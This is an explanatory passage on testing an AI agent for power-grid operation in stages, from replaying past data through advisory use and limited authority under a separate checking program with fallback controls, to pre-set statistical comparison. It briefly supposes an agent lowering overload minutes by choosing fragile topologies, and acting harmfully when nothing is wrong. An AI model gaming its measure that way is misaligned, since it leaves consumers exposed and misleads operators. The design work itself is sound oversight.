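**1. Replaying past data.** Researchers train the agent on records up to a certain date and test it on later ones. This avoids the overlap between training and test data that probably inflated the Jiangsu results. Whenever the operators acted, the agent proposes an action, and the operators' own software checks whether the grid would then survive the loss of any component. The test should include quiet days as well as near misses, because an agent can also do harm by acting when nothing is wrong.

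**2. The agent advises operators.** Tjhay and colleagues describe a suitable arrangement, in which the operator sees a recommended action with its predicted effect and the agent's confidence, then accepts it, asks for more information or looks for another action. Engineers review every suggestion, including the rejected ones. If they find no harmful suggestions among 1,000, the true rate is probably below 0.3%. An agent that acts ten times a day could still take about 11 harmful actions a year at that rate, so it would need further checks before it could act alone. Having the operators work some shifts with the advice and some without would measure its benefit.

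**3. The agent gets limited authority.** The agent controls one area and takes only actions that operators can quickly reverse. A separate program checks each action, and the existing controls take over if the agent stops, breaks a limit or receives suspicious data. The agent and the existing controls take turns by day or week, in random order, much as in the cooling trials by Luo and colleagues. Each period starts from the standard topology, so neither controller starts with problems left by the other.

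Each period's results should count towards the controller scheduled for that period, even if the old controls take over as a fallback. Otherwise, the agent's worst hours could be counted towards the old controls, making the agent look more reliable than it is.

**4. Compare the results by rules set in advance.** Before the agent takes control, the researchers publish the main measure, how long the trial will run, how storms will be treated and when the trial can stop early. If they tested 20 unrelated measures at the 5% significance level and the agent had no effect, there would be a 64% chance that at least one appeared significant. They should report results with and without major events, because an agent that helps only during storms would seem useless if those events were left out.

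Minutes of overload are a practical main measure because overloads are fairly common. But an agent could reduce those minutes by choosing topologies in which a consumer depends on a single line. The trial should therefore also measure how much of the time the grid could survive the loss of any one component. The trial should cover summer and winter peaks.

The frequencies measured in the trial can then replace assumptions in a rare-event simulation that estimates the blackout rate. Checking that estimate against real blackouts would require many operators to pool their records. For example, 47 grids with the agent and 47 similar grids without it would provide the necessary 470 years of operation per group in a decade.
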